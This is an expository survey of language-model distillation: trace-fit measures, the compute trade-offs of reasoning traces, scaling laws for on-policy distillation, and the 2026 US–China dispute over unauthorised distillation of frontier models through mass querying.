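Yang and colleagues propose a measure of how well traces suit a student, the rank-surprisal ratio, which requires no training. They run the student on the teacher's trace and record two numbers for each token. One is its surprisal, which is the student's loss on that token. The other is its rank among all the tokens the student might have chosen, where 1 is the most likely. The ratio for a whole trace is the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the surprisals, and lower is better. Three invented tokens show what it favours:

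| Student's probability for the token | Rank | Surprisal | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.001 | 60 | 6.91 | 8.69 |

The student would probably have written the top token anyway, so it has little to learn from that token. The bottom token is unfamiliar to the student. The middle token has the lowest ratio because the student gave it a low probability but still ranked it near the top. Dividing the sums instead of averaging single-token ratios keeps near-certain tokens from dominating the result, since their surprisal is almost zero.

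Surprisal alone is a worse guide to choosing traces than the rank-surprisal ratio. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, traces from Magistral Small had a lower average surprisal than those from Qwen3-8B (0.55 versus 0.65), which would favour Magistral. But the student scored 52.0 with Qwen3-8B's traces and 47.6 with Magistral's. The rank-surprisal ratio, where lower is better, orders them correctly, at 2.89 for Qwen3-8B and 3.09 for Magistral.

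Over the 11 teachers, the ratio's rank correlation with the student's final score averaged 0.86. It can therefore help a developer choose among available teachers using a small sample of their traces. It does not predict how accurate the student will be, and the evidence comes from mathematics.

A teacher can also be trained to write explanations that suit its students. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model each problem with its solution, so it did not have to solve the problem itself, and trained it to write the explanation in between. The reward was higher when the explanation made the solution more probable under a student model and when the student model gave each step a high probability without access to the solution. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 17,000 of these explanations averaged 49.5 percent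 on three tests, compared with 46.6 percent for one trained on an existing set of the same size built from much larger models' traces. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the scores were 73.2 and 71.5 percent.

Another measure of fit is prefix recovery, which tests how often a student can finish a teacher's correct solution. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave students the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a solution, sampled four continuations from each point, and measured the share that reached the right answer. On the same 1,000 solutions, Qwen3 students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 71.0, 85.5 and 91.9 percent. Most of the improvement came from the half of the solutions that were hard for the smallest student to continue, where recovery rose from 48.0 to 84.8 percent. Even a correct solution can be of limited use to a small model, which often cannot finish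 it from partway through.

The two smaller students also gained the most when Li, Guo and colleagues trained them to match a teacher's full probabilities. The 0.6-billion-parameter student improved by 4.3 points on a set of olympiad problems, while the 4-billion-parameter student did not improve. Prefix recovery might therefore help a developer decide when the teacher's probabilities are worth getting. A trace with high recovery can still be poor training material, because a student that can easily finish a solution may have little left to learn from it.

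### When long traces repay their cost

Most studies compare students of the same size, which favours long traces because students trained on them use more compute, both in training and when answering. If traces make the examples ten times longer, training a 1.5-billion-parameter student on them takes as much compute as training a 15-billion-parameter student on short answers.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, asked which of the two is the better use of compute. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, can answer with or without a trace, so they had it answer the same 1.3 million prompts both ways. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on each version. At equal size, the traces usually helped:

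| Student's parameters | Open-ended mathematics, short answers | Open-ended mathematics, traces | General multiple choice, short answers | General multiple choice, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

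At equal compute, the result mostly reversed. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers was about as accurate as a 3-billion-parameter one trained on traces, and took a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers matched a 1.5-billion-parameter one trained on traces, which took 1.6 times as much compute. Boizard and colleagues conclude that short answers usually give the best or nearly the best accuracy for a given amount of compute. Traces were competitive only on open-ended tasks and for students of 7 billion parameters or more. They are inconsistent about whether traces in that range give the best accuracy for the compute used in training, or only for the compute used in answering.

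Much of the extra text that small student models write does not help them solve the problem. Reasoning traces were 1.5 to 2 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, and the smaller models often restated the problem or followed dead ends.

The subject of the traces also mattered. With the larger, general set, Boizard and colleagues found that traces raised the 0.5-billion-parameter student's score on open-ended mathematics from 17.7 to 22.4 percent. When they used 300,000 mathematics examples instead, traces lowered the score from 14.5 to 9.2 percent. This supports the suspicion that small students do poorly partly because their training data is narrow or scarce.

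The comparison covers only the student's compute, but writing the traces also takes compute. The teacher uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 44 billion FLOPs, slightly more than training a 7-billion-parameter student on that token. Longer traces therefore also require more compute from the teacher, unless published traces are already available.

Using fewer traces takes less compute. When Boizard and colleagues trained students on short answers first and then on traces for the last 25 to 50 percent of the examples, the students kept most of the gain in accuracy. Mixing the two throughout training, with traces making up less than half of the examples, improved the students' performance in mathematics and kept their answers short.

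Training on shortened traces lowers the student's accuracy. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.6 percent when trained on the original traces and 83.4 or 81.7 percent when trained on versions that other models had condensed. The original traces gave better results for every teacher and student tested. Truncating the traces can be worse than omitting them. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that learned to operate websites completed 41.5 percent of its tasks when trained with full traces, 33.6 percent with none and 26.8 percent when each passage of reasoning was cut off after 250 characters. The student trained on truncated traces had probably learned to stop reasoning mid-thought.

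### Does the teacher teach reasoning or draw it out?

Researchers disagree about what the student gains from training on a teacher's reasoning traces. Some think it learns new methods of reasoning. Others think the base model can already do most of the reasoning, and that training on the traces gets it to use this ability by writing at length, checking its steps and trying again.

The strongest support for drawing out is how few traces a capable model needs. Cetin and colleagues list results for students trained on an existing set of 17,000 traces and on 1,000 of the same kind:

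| Student | AIME 2024 before | After 1,000 traces | After 17,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.7 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

The larger model gained 20 points from a thousand worked solutions, which can hardly contain enough mathematics to explain the gain, and the smaller model solved only one more problem after training on the same number. This suggests that the traces switch on an ability the larger model already has. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) similarly argues that 920 solutions by R1 to old AIME problems can improve a 32-billion-parameter base model more than reinforcement learning does. But the larger model may instead learn faster from each example. It also solved another five problems after training on the next 16,000 traces, which is harder to explain if the traces only switch on an existing ability.

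Li, Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long traces mainly changed how readily the student used words such as "wait", "but" and "let". The student may have learned only a style, or it may also have learned to check its work, since "wait" often introduces a check that finds a mistake.

Reinforcement learning provides another kind of evidence, because it rewards right answers without showing the model any reasoning. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports applying it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before the first reasoning model, and so cannot have been pretrained on any reasoning model's traces. The model reached 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. Some ability to reason at length was therefore available without a teacher. Yet DeepSeek's early attempts with its own models of 7 and 16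 billion parameters failed, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Evidently, a base model has to be good enough before reinforcement learning can improve its reasoning much.

*NaturalThoughts* reports gains up to 500,000 examples, which is evidence against the view that traces only draw out an ability the student already has, since the benefit should then level off early. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because repeating a small set of traces can help more than adding new ones. A more informative experiment would vary the number of different traces and train each student with its best number of repetitions.

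*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* suggests that each view is right about different problems. A student that could solve only easy AIME problems mainly needed R1's style of reasoning and room to write long answers to solve medium ones too. On hard problems, accuracy rose with the amount of training data, then levelled off. With several attempts at each problem, students trained on small sets could solve as many as R1, but much less reliably. For such problems, further training may make a rare success more frequent without adding a new method. To find out whether training had added one, researchers would have to give the base model many attempts at the same problems before it saw any traces.

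## On-policy distillation: laws for a teacher that scores the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes answers and the teacher scores them. A student trained on the teacher's reasoning traces instead learns from text that it might never have written. The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all report substantial gains from on-policy distillation, according to Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

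### How the teacher scores an answer

In its simplest form, each round of training has four steps:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer, drawing each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and gives its own probability for each token the student wrote.
3. The score of each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
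4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers.

In the earlier example of the sleeping cat, the scores are as follows:

| Word the student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.18 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.41 |
| roof | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 |

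The average score, weighted by how often the student writes each word, is −0.157. This is the negative reverse KL divergence, so raising the average score brings the student closer to the teacher.

A student trained on its teacher's text sees few of the mistakes it will make itself, so it gets little practice recovering from them. This matters most when answers are long. Suppose a student goes wrong on one token in 10,000 and never recovers. In a 1,000-token answer, an average of about 50 tokens would then be spoiled by an earlier mistake. If the student recovered immediately, an average of only 0.1 tokens would be wrong. On-policy distillation has the teacher score the student's own answers, an approach Song and Zheng trace to DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert advises a learner on situations the learner has reached itself. The approach works only if the teacher can continue well from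 a flawed answer and the student can learn to do the same.

The method needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which a service that returns only its model's answers doesn't provide. The two models also have to divide text into the same tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the strongest teachers usually offer neither these probabilities nor matching tokens. As a partial substitute, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained another model to tell the student's answers from those of the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and rewarded the student for answers that looked like the teacher's. On a test of chat questions graded by GPT-4o, their 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 after text distillation and 51.7 for the teacher. However, the weakest student scored 44.0 before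 distillation, so this scale hardly separates strong models from weak ones.

Scoring only the student's own tokens also limits what it can learn. When the student writes "roof", the teacher's negative score lowers the student's own score for that word and raises its scores for other words in proportion to the probabilities it already gives them. A good word with a very low probability therefore gains almost nothing. In the artificial tasks of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students reached over 95 percent accuracy on a new skill, but at most about 30 percent when the answers depended on facts they lacked. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared small students before and after distillation. In all 27 settings, the distilled student solved fewer problems in one attempt than the original student had solved at least once in many attempts.

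### Origin and reported costs

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, brought the method to language models at about the same time as another team. They distilled a 3-billion-parameter model into students of 77 to 800 million parameters. Depending on the task, the students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as with older forms of distillation. In summarising news, the smallest student, trained on 5 percent of the articles and no human summaries, beat full-distribution distillation on the complete dataset.

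Interest in on-policy distillation grew after developers compared the compute it uses with that of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) cites the Qwen team's figures for a student that initially scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. The teacher's scores show where an answer went wrong, while reinforcement learning gives only one score for the whole answer.

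Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled the trained model into the original one. Distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning. These comparisons leave out the compute used to make the teacher, which in this case included the reinforcement learning that distillation was supposed to replace.

### Twenty-five pairs of models

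The most detailed study of how the outcome depends on the teacher and the student is *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, which Yuntai Bao and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the company Kuaishou published in September 2026. They took Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and taught them to follow instructions. They then made a teacher from a copy of each model by training it with reinforcement learning on 14,800 mathematics problems. They paired each of the five teachers with each of the five students and ran distillation once for each of the 25 pairs, for up to 580 updates. They measured accuracy, G, on 6,300 other problems.

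Bao and colleagues tracked how far each student had moved from its starting point. Their measure, d, is the square root of the average KL divergence per token between the student and its starting version. In every run, accuracy first rose in a nearly straight line:

G ≈ c + m × d

The line fitted the first 30 measurements well, with R² between 0.93 and 0.99. The slope m ranged from 0.175 to 0.721, so at d = 0.1 accuracy had risen by about 2 to 7 percentage points. A small change in a model's parameters changes accuracy in proportion to the size of the change and KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size, so a straight line is expected at the beginning of any smooth training run. How long it lasts has to be measured, and in these runs it typically lasted until d was about 0.3.

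After that, some students kept improving slowly, others levelled off, and some got worse, most clearly those with the smallest teacher. Where accuracy fell, the teacher's scores for the student's answers kept rising, so the student was becoming more like its teacher while solving fewer problems. A developer therefore needs problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Busbridge and colleagues had seen something similar in pretraining, where a large student first beat its small teacher and then drifted back to the teacher's loss. The results below are each student's best score during its run.

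Every student that was larger than its teacher ended up better than that teacher at its peak. Five of these pairs show how much the student contributed:

| Student's parameters | Teacher's parameters | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy before (%) | Student's peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 39.8 | 61.0 | 72.7 |
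| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 63.6 | 61.5 | 77.5 |
| 7 billion | 3 billion | 73.6 | 60.1 | 80.3 |
| 14 billion | 0.5 billion | 39.8 | 72.6 | 77.7 |

The 14-billion-parameter student was already far ahead of its smallest teacher, so beating that teacher meant little, though the student's improvement is still notable. The 7-billion-parameter student's result with the 3-billion-parameter teacher is more impressive, since the student started 13.5 points behind and finished 6.7 ahead. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the student still worked better than using any smaller teacher. The three starting scores for the 7-billion-parameter student come from the same model, so differences of about a point can be noise.

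After one pass of text distillation, in which students trained on text written by a weak 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, every student's accuracy was close to the teacher's. The 14-billion-parameter student had lost 32 points. On-policy training afterwards did not make up the loss.

Larger teachers did not always help small students. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored highest with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, at 40.8 percent, and dropped to 39.0 percent with the 7-billion teacher and 37.7 percent with the 14-billion one. The 3-billion student did best with a teacher of its own size. The two largest students improved with each larger teacher, reaching 81.9 and 87.3 percent.

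### A formula for the remaining errors

Bao and colleagues fitted a law to the share of problems that the student still gets wrong at its peak:

1 − G = A × N_S^(−α) × N_T^(−β) × (1 − G_T)^ζ

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameters in billions, and G_T is the teacher's accuracy. The fitted constants and their 95 percent intervals are:

| Constant | Value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.93 to 1.04 |
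| α | 0.304 | 0.286 to 0.317 |
| β | −0.267 | −0.311 to −0.229 |
| ζ | 0.952 | 0.898 to 1.035 |

Because ζ is close to 1, halving the teacher's errors nearly halves the student's. β is negative, so if two teachers are equally accurate but one has twice the parameters, the larger teacher's student makes 20 percent more errors.

For example, suppose a 14-billion-parameter student has a teacher that scores 80 percent. If the teacher has 7 billion parameters, the student's predicted error is

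0.97 × 0.448 × 1.681 × 0.216 = 0.158,

which is an accuracy of about 84 percent. If the teacher has 1.5 billion parameters, the third factor falls to 1.114 and the predicted accuracy rises to between 89 and 90 percent. This second case is a long extrapolation. The study's 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored only 63.6 percent, and no student reached 89 percent with any teacher.

A larger teacher usually has a higher score, which more than offsets the penalty for its size. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with the 3-billion-parameter one raises the 7-billion-parameter student's predicted errors by 20 percent because the teacher is larger, and lowers them by 26 percent because it is more accurate. The predicted net reduction is about 11 percent, and the measured reduction was 12 percent.

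Bao and colleagues cap the law for teachers larger than their students by replacing such a teacher's size and accuracy with those of the teacher that matches the student's size. The capped law therefore predicts about 39 percent for the 0.5-billion-parameter student with all five teachers. This prediction reflects the levelling off but not the decline from 40.8 to 37.7 percent.

When Bao and colleagues refitted the law without the largest student or the largest teacher, it predicted the missing results to within 0.7 points. A harder test removed each model size in turn. The law's typical error was then 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for a law that uses only the teacher's accuracy and 3.4 for one that uses only the teacher's size.

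The effect of student size may have little to do with distillation. The students' errors fell with size at almost the same rate before distillation (an exponent of 0.326) as after it (0.304). Dividing one fitted law by the other shows that a given teacher removes roughly the same share of errors from small and large students. For the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, the fitted share is about a quarter, and the measured shares ranged from about 18 to 30 percent.

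### Why teachers with equal scores can differ

The 25 original runs could not separate the effects of the teacher's size and accuracy, because the two rose together. In the form the law uses, size and remaining errors had a correlation of −0.9999. Bao and colleagues needed large teachers with unusually low scores, which they took from another experiment. There, they had distilled the smallest teacher into a larger model, used that model to teach a still larger one, and so on. Adding five runs from these chains weakened the correlation to −0.95, which was enough to fit β and ζ separately.

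The chains also include a case where the higher-scoring teacher produced the slightly worse student. A 1.5-billion-parameter model taught by the smallest teacher scored 53.0 percent, above that teacher's 39.8. Yet a 3-billion-parameter student scored 60.4 percent when taught by the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 61.4 percent when taught by the smallest teacher. A one-point difference between single runs is weak evidence by itself, but all five chains ended with a lower score than direct distillation from the smallest teacher.

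In one further run, Bao and colleagues tested the prediction on a teacher they had not used in the fit. They taught the 7-billion-parameter student with a version of the 3-billion-parameter teacher from a tenth of the way through its reinforcement learning, when it scored 66.0 percent.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's peak (%) | Predicted by the law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, fully trained | 63.6 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
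| 3 billion parameters, partly trained | 66.0 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| 3 billion parameters, fully trained | 73.6 | 80.3 | 79.6 |

The partly trained teacher was larger and slightly more accurate than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but its student scored 3.7 points lower, a gap well beyond the usual noise. A law based on teacher size or accuracy alone would have ranked the two teachers in the wrong order.

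The claim about size therefore rests on five extra runs and one test, and in all of them the larger teacher was also trained differently. Reinforcement learning improved the fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher by about 23 points, but the partly trained one by only about 14. In the example from the chains, the worse teacher gained 14 points in training and the better one more than 20. So the student may be learning what the teacher gained in its last stage of training, and size may matter only because a large model needs less of that training to reach a given score. But this can't fully explain the results, because the largest fully trained teacher gained the least and still produced the best students.

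Li, Zuo and colleagues found other evidence that the last stage of training matters. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had already improved and distilled its own earlier version into it, which erased all of the student's gains. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, also without this extra training, lowered the student to about the same level, even though the teacher scored slightly higher than the student had. In two other comparisons, teachers with additional reinforcement learning produced much larger gains than the same teachers without it.

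Several teams have therefore changed the score to reward only what the teacher learned during reinforcement learning. They subtract the log-probability that the teacher gave before that training, instead of the student's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that this improves students that already outscore the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) supports a similar approach, arguing that directly imitating a weaker model is ineffective and damages the student's general ability. However, Bao and colleagues found that ordinary scoring also helped large students up to a point. In their tests, the new score added two to four points with the smallest teacher and changed results by at most about one point with larger ones.

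### A small teacher during mid-training

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, used on-policy distillation during mid-training, an earlier stage in which developers continue pretraining on specialised text. They cut passages from mathematical web pages at chosen points and had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student continue them. A teacher with 4 or 14 billion parameters then scored the 16 tokens to which the student gave the highest probabilities at each position. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved per attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts, for two mathematics tests.

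| Model | MATH-500, per attempt | MATH-500, in 16 attempts | Minerva, per attempt | Minerva, in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 18.5 | 76.6 | 4.7 | 30.5 |
| 4B teacher | 21.3 | 84.8 | 5.6 | 34.9 |
| 14B teacher | 68.6 | 94.2 | 24.0 | 51.5 |
| Student with 4B teacher | 30.5 | 82.8 | 7.0 | 34.9 |
| Student with 14B teacher | 29.9 | 82.4 | 8.0 | 36.0 |

The 14-billion-parameter teacher was more than three times as accurate per attempt, but the two students were almost equally good. Before distillation, the student could already solve most of the MATH-500 problems occasionally, and distillation mainly made it solve them more often.

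Zheng and colleagues suggest that the student may be too small to use the finer detail in the larger teacher's probabilities, or that both teachers may give similar scores to a small student's text, even if their own writing abilities differ greatly. Experiments by Li, Zuo and colleagues support the second explanation, since their 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter teachers had nearly the same effect on one student.

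Other comparisons give similar results for larger students but conflicting results for the smallest ones. *Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that diffusion models of 4 and 8 billion parameters did at least as well with a teacher of their own size as with a 32-billion-parameter one, but a 0.6-billion-parameter student gained from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which judged teachers by whether their corrections pointed in a useful direction, found instead that the best teacher for a 0.6-billion-parameter student was the student itself after seeing a correct solution. A 1.7-billion-parameter student, however, got better corrections from an 8-billion-parameter model on one of the tests.

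### Comparison with the pretraining law

The 2025 pretraining law and the on-policy law both predict the student's quality from power laws, and both imply that a stronger teacher eventually stops helping. They differ on most other points:

| | Pretraining law | On-policy law |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of quality | Loss on web text | Errors on mathematics problems |
| Description of the teacher | Its loss | Its accuracy and its size |
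| Can the student beat its teacher? | Never, according to the formula | Yes, if it is larger |
| Best size for a fully trained teacher | Often about nine times the student's size | About the student's size |
| Beyond the best teacher | The student gets worse | The prediction stays the same |
| Amount of training | Number of distillation tokens | Not included |

Some of these differences arise because the on-policy students had already been pretrained. A pretrained student may contain more knowledge than its teacher, and distillation only has to improve how the student uses that knowledge.

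The disagreement about teacher size may be smaller than it looks. In pretraining, Lu and Liu found that teachers with equal loss were equally useful for text like the student's training text, but that a small teacher trained for a long time was sometimes better for other text. Mathematics problems may resemble that second case, because a teacher's average result on one kind of text or test doesn't capture everything it can pass on. Settling the question would require training teachers of different sizes to the same accuracy by the same method.

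The missing term for the amount of training is harder to supply. A student can answer one question many times, and each different answer gives the teacher something new to score. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 5,120 of its own answers to a single mathematics question, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. Counting questions would therefore badly underestimate the amount of training data, while counting tokens would ignore how much the answers overlap. Song and Zheng note that the student's answers also change as it learns, so the training data depend on the student as well as on the developer's choices.

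## How easily a model can be copied by querying it

A company that sells access to a model usually lets customers see the model's answers but not its probabilities, parameters or training data. A rival can still collect the answers and train its own model on them, which is text distillation from a teacher the rival doesn't own. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers tested how much ability this passes on, and in 2026 the practice became a subject of dispute between the US and Chinese governments.

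### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models came close to ChatGPT in quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues checked these reports in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

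Tests with fixed answers gave a much less flattering result. The table shows the percentage of factual questions that each model answered correctly.

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 examples of similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad set of conversations lowered both models' scores, possibly in part because they learned to chat when the test required short answers. Training on the narrow set closed 5 of the 14 points between the smaller model and ChatGPT, and 7 of the 11 points for the larger one.

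The models mostly learned style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model did the same 13 percent of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81 percent of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered the question a second time. The imitation models also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, which probably raised their scores from raters who didn't check the facts.

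Adding more conversations barely changed the ratings or the test scores, but starting from a larger base model improved both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take a dataset much closer in size to a pretraining corpus, and that developers of open models would gain more by building better base models.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning traces made imitation far more effective in mathematics and programming. Cetin and colleagues list results in which 17,000 traces more than doubled a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024. No amount of chat data had produced a similar gain in the imitation models of 2023. Traces contain the intermediate steps that a student needs to practise, which chat answers often leave out.

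This fits the 2023 findings better than it first appears, because training on mathematics traces is a kind of narrow imitation, which had already worked for factual questions, and the newer students started from much stronger base models. The gap between Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B after training on the same traces showed that the base model still matters a great deal.

### The allegations of 2026

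The US developers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported in February 2026 that others were distilling their models without permission. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The most detailed report was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models without permission.

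The requests focused on coding, using software tools and reasoning in long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A larger case followed in June, when Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In October, the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project collected these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and reported a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. It cautions that these are allegations by the provider, that nobody has independently verified the counts, and that the figures for different companies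 cover different periods.

The US government adopted the companies' position in April. In a White House memorandum, science adviser Michael Kratsios described industrial-scale campaigns that let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He also acknowledged that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

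On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further in a joint advisory. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies write that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also say that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this and give no direct evidence of state direction.

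According to SecureWorld, the advisory says that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the models DeepSeek targeted. All three came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions. Their presence on the list therefore does not show that distillation produced the original R1.

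### China's reply and borrowing in both directions

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. People's Daily's *Politicizing a technical issue exposes U.S. hegemonic logic* (2026) argues that the American companies' terms of use are themselves the problem, because they shut out competitors from countries such as China. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

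Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the Chinese foreign ministry did not dispute what the advisory says about each company, and that no company was known to have rebutted it either. China's position may be more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials, meeting their American counterparts in Chengdu in July, said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

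Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that some of this work is public (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 bilingual examples made from about 5,000 selected answers by OpenAI's o1. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. The government documents encourage distillation to spread AI through manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

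These documents are better evidence that the practice is common than that it is decisive. The Shanghai dataset is small, and the researchers behind it warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

American developers also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Western labs that use Chinese models as teachers and sources of synthetic data, and gives Thinking Machines Lab's model Inkling as an example. It also cites a finding that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* reports signs of Chinese models in two American coding products, Cursor's Composer and Cognition's SWE-1.5. The public OpenThoughts datasets also include traces from the Chinese models R1 and QwQ-32B.

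The cases differ in what the developer permits. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the parameters of such models for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. SCSP therefore objects to deception and the evasion of access controls, not to distillation as such. Breaking a provider's terms is a breach of contract, but it is less clear whether it is also theft of trade secrets. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says it could be, to the extent that a copier recreates a competitor's training data.

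### How much text 45 million exchanges could contain

Anthropic counts exchanges, but scaling laws use tokens. Anthropic did not publish the length of the answers, so the next table assumes 2,000 tokens per answer, about the length of a long explanation or a short program. It also shows 10,000 as an alternative for long reasoning traces.

| Company | Exchanges | Billions of tokens at 2,000 each | Billions of tokens at 10,000 each |
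|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 6.8 | 34 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 | 130 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 58 | 288 |

The total is about 90 billion tokens under the first assumption and 450 billion under the second. The advisory describes "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests an average closer to the first assumption.

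This is very little data compared with pretraining. DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* reports over 20 trillion for a model with 3 billion active parameters. All four companies' exchanges together would equal 0.6 percent of V3's corpus, or 3 percent assuming the longer answers.

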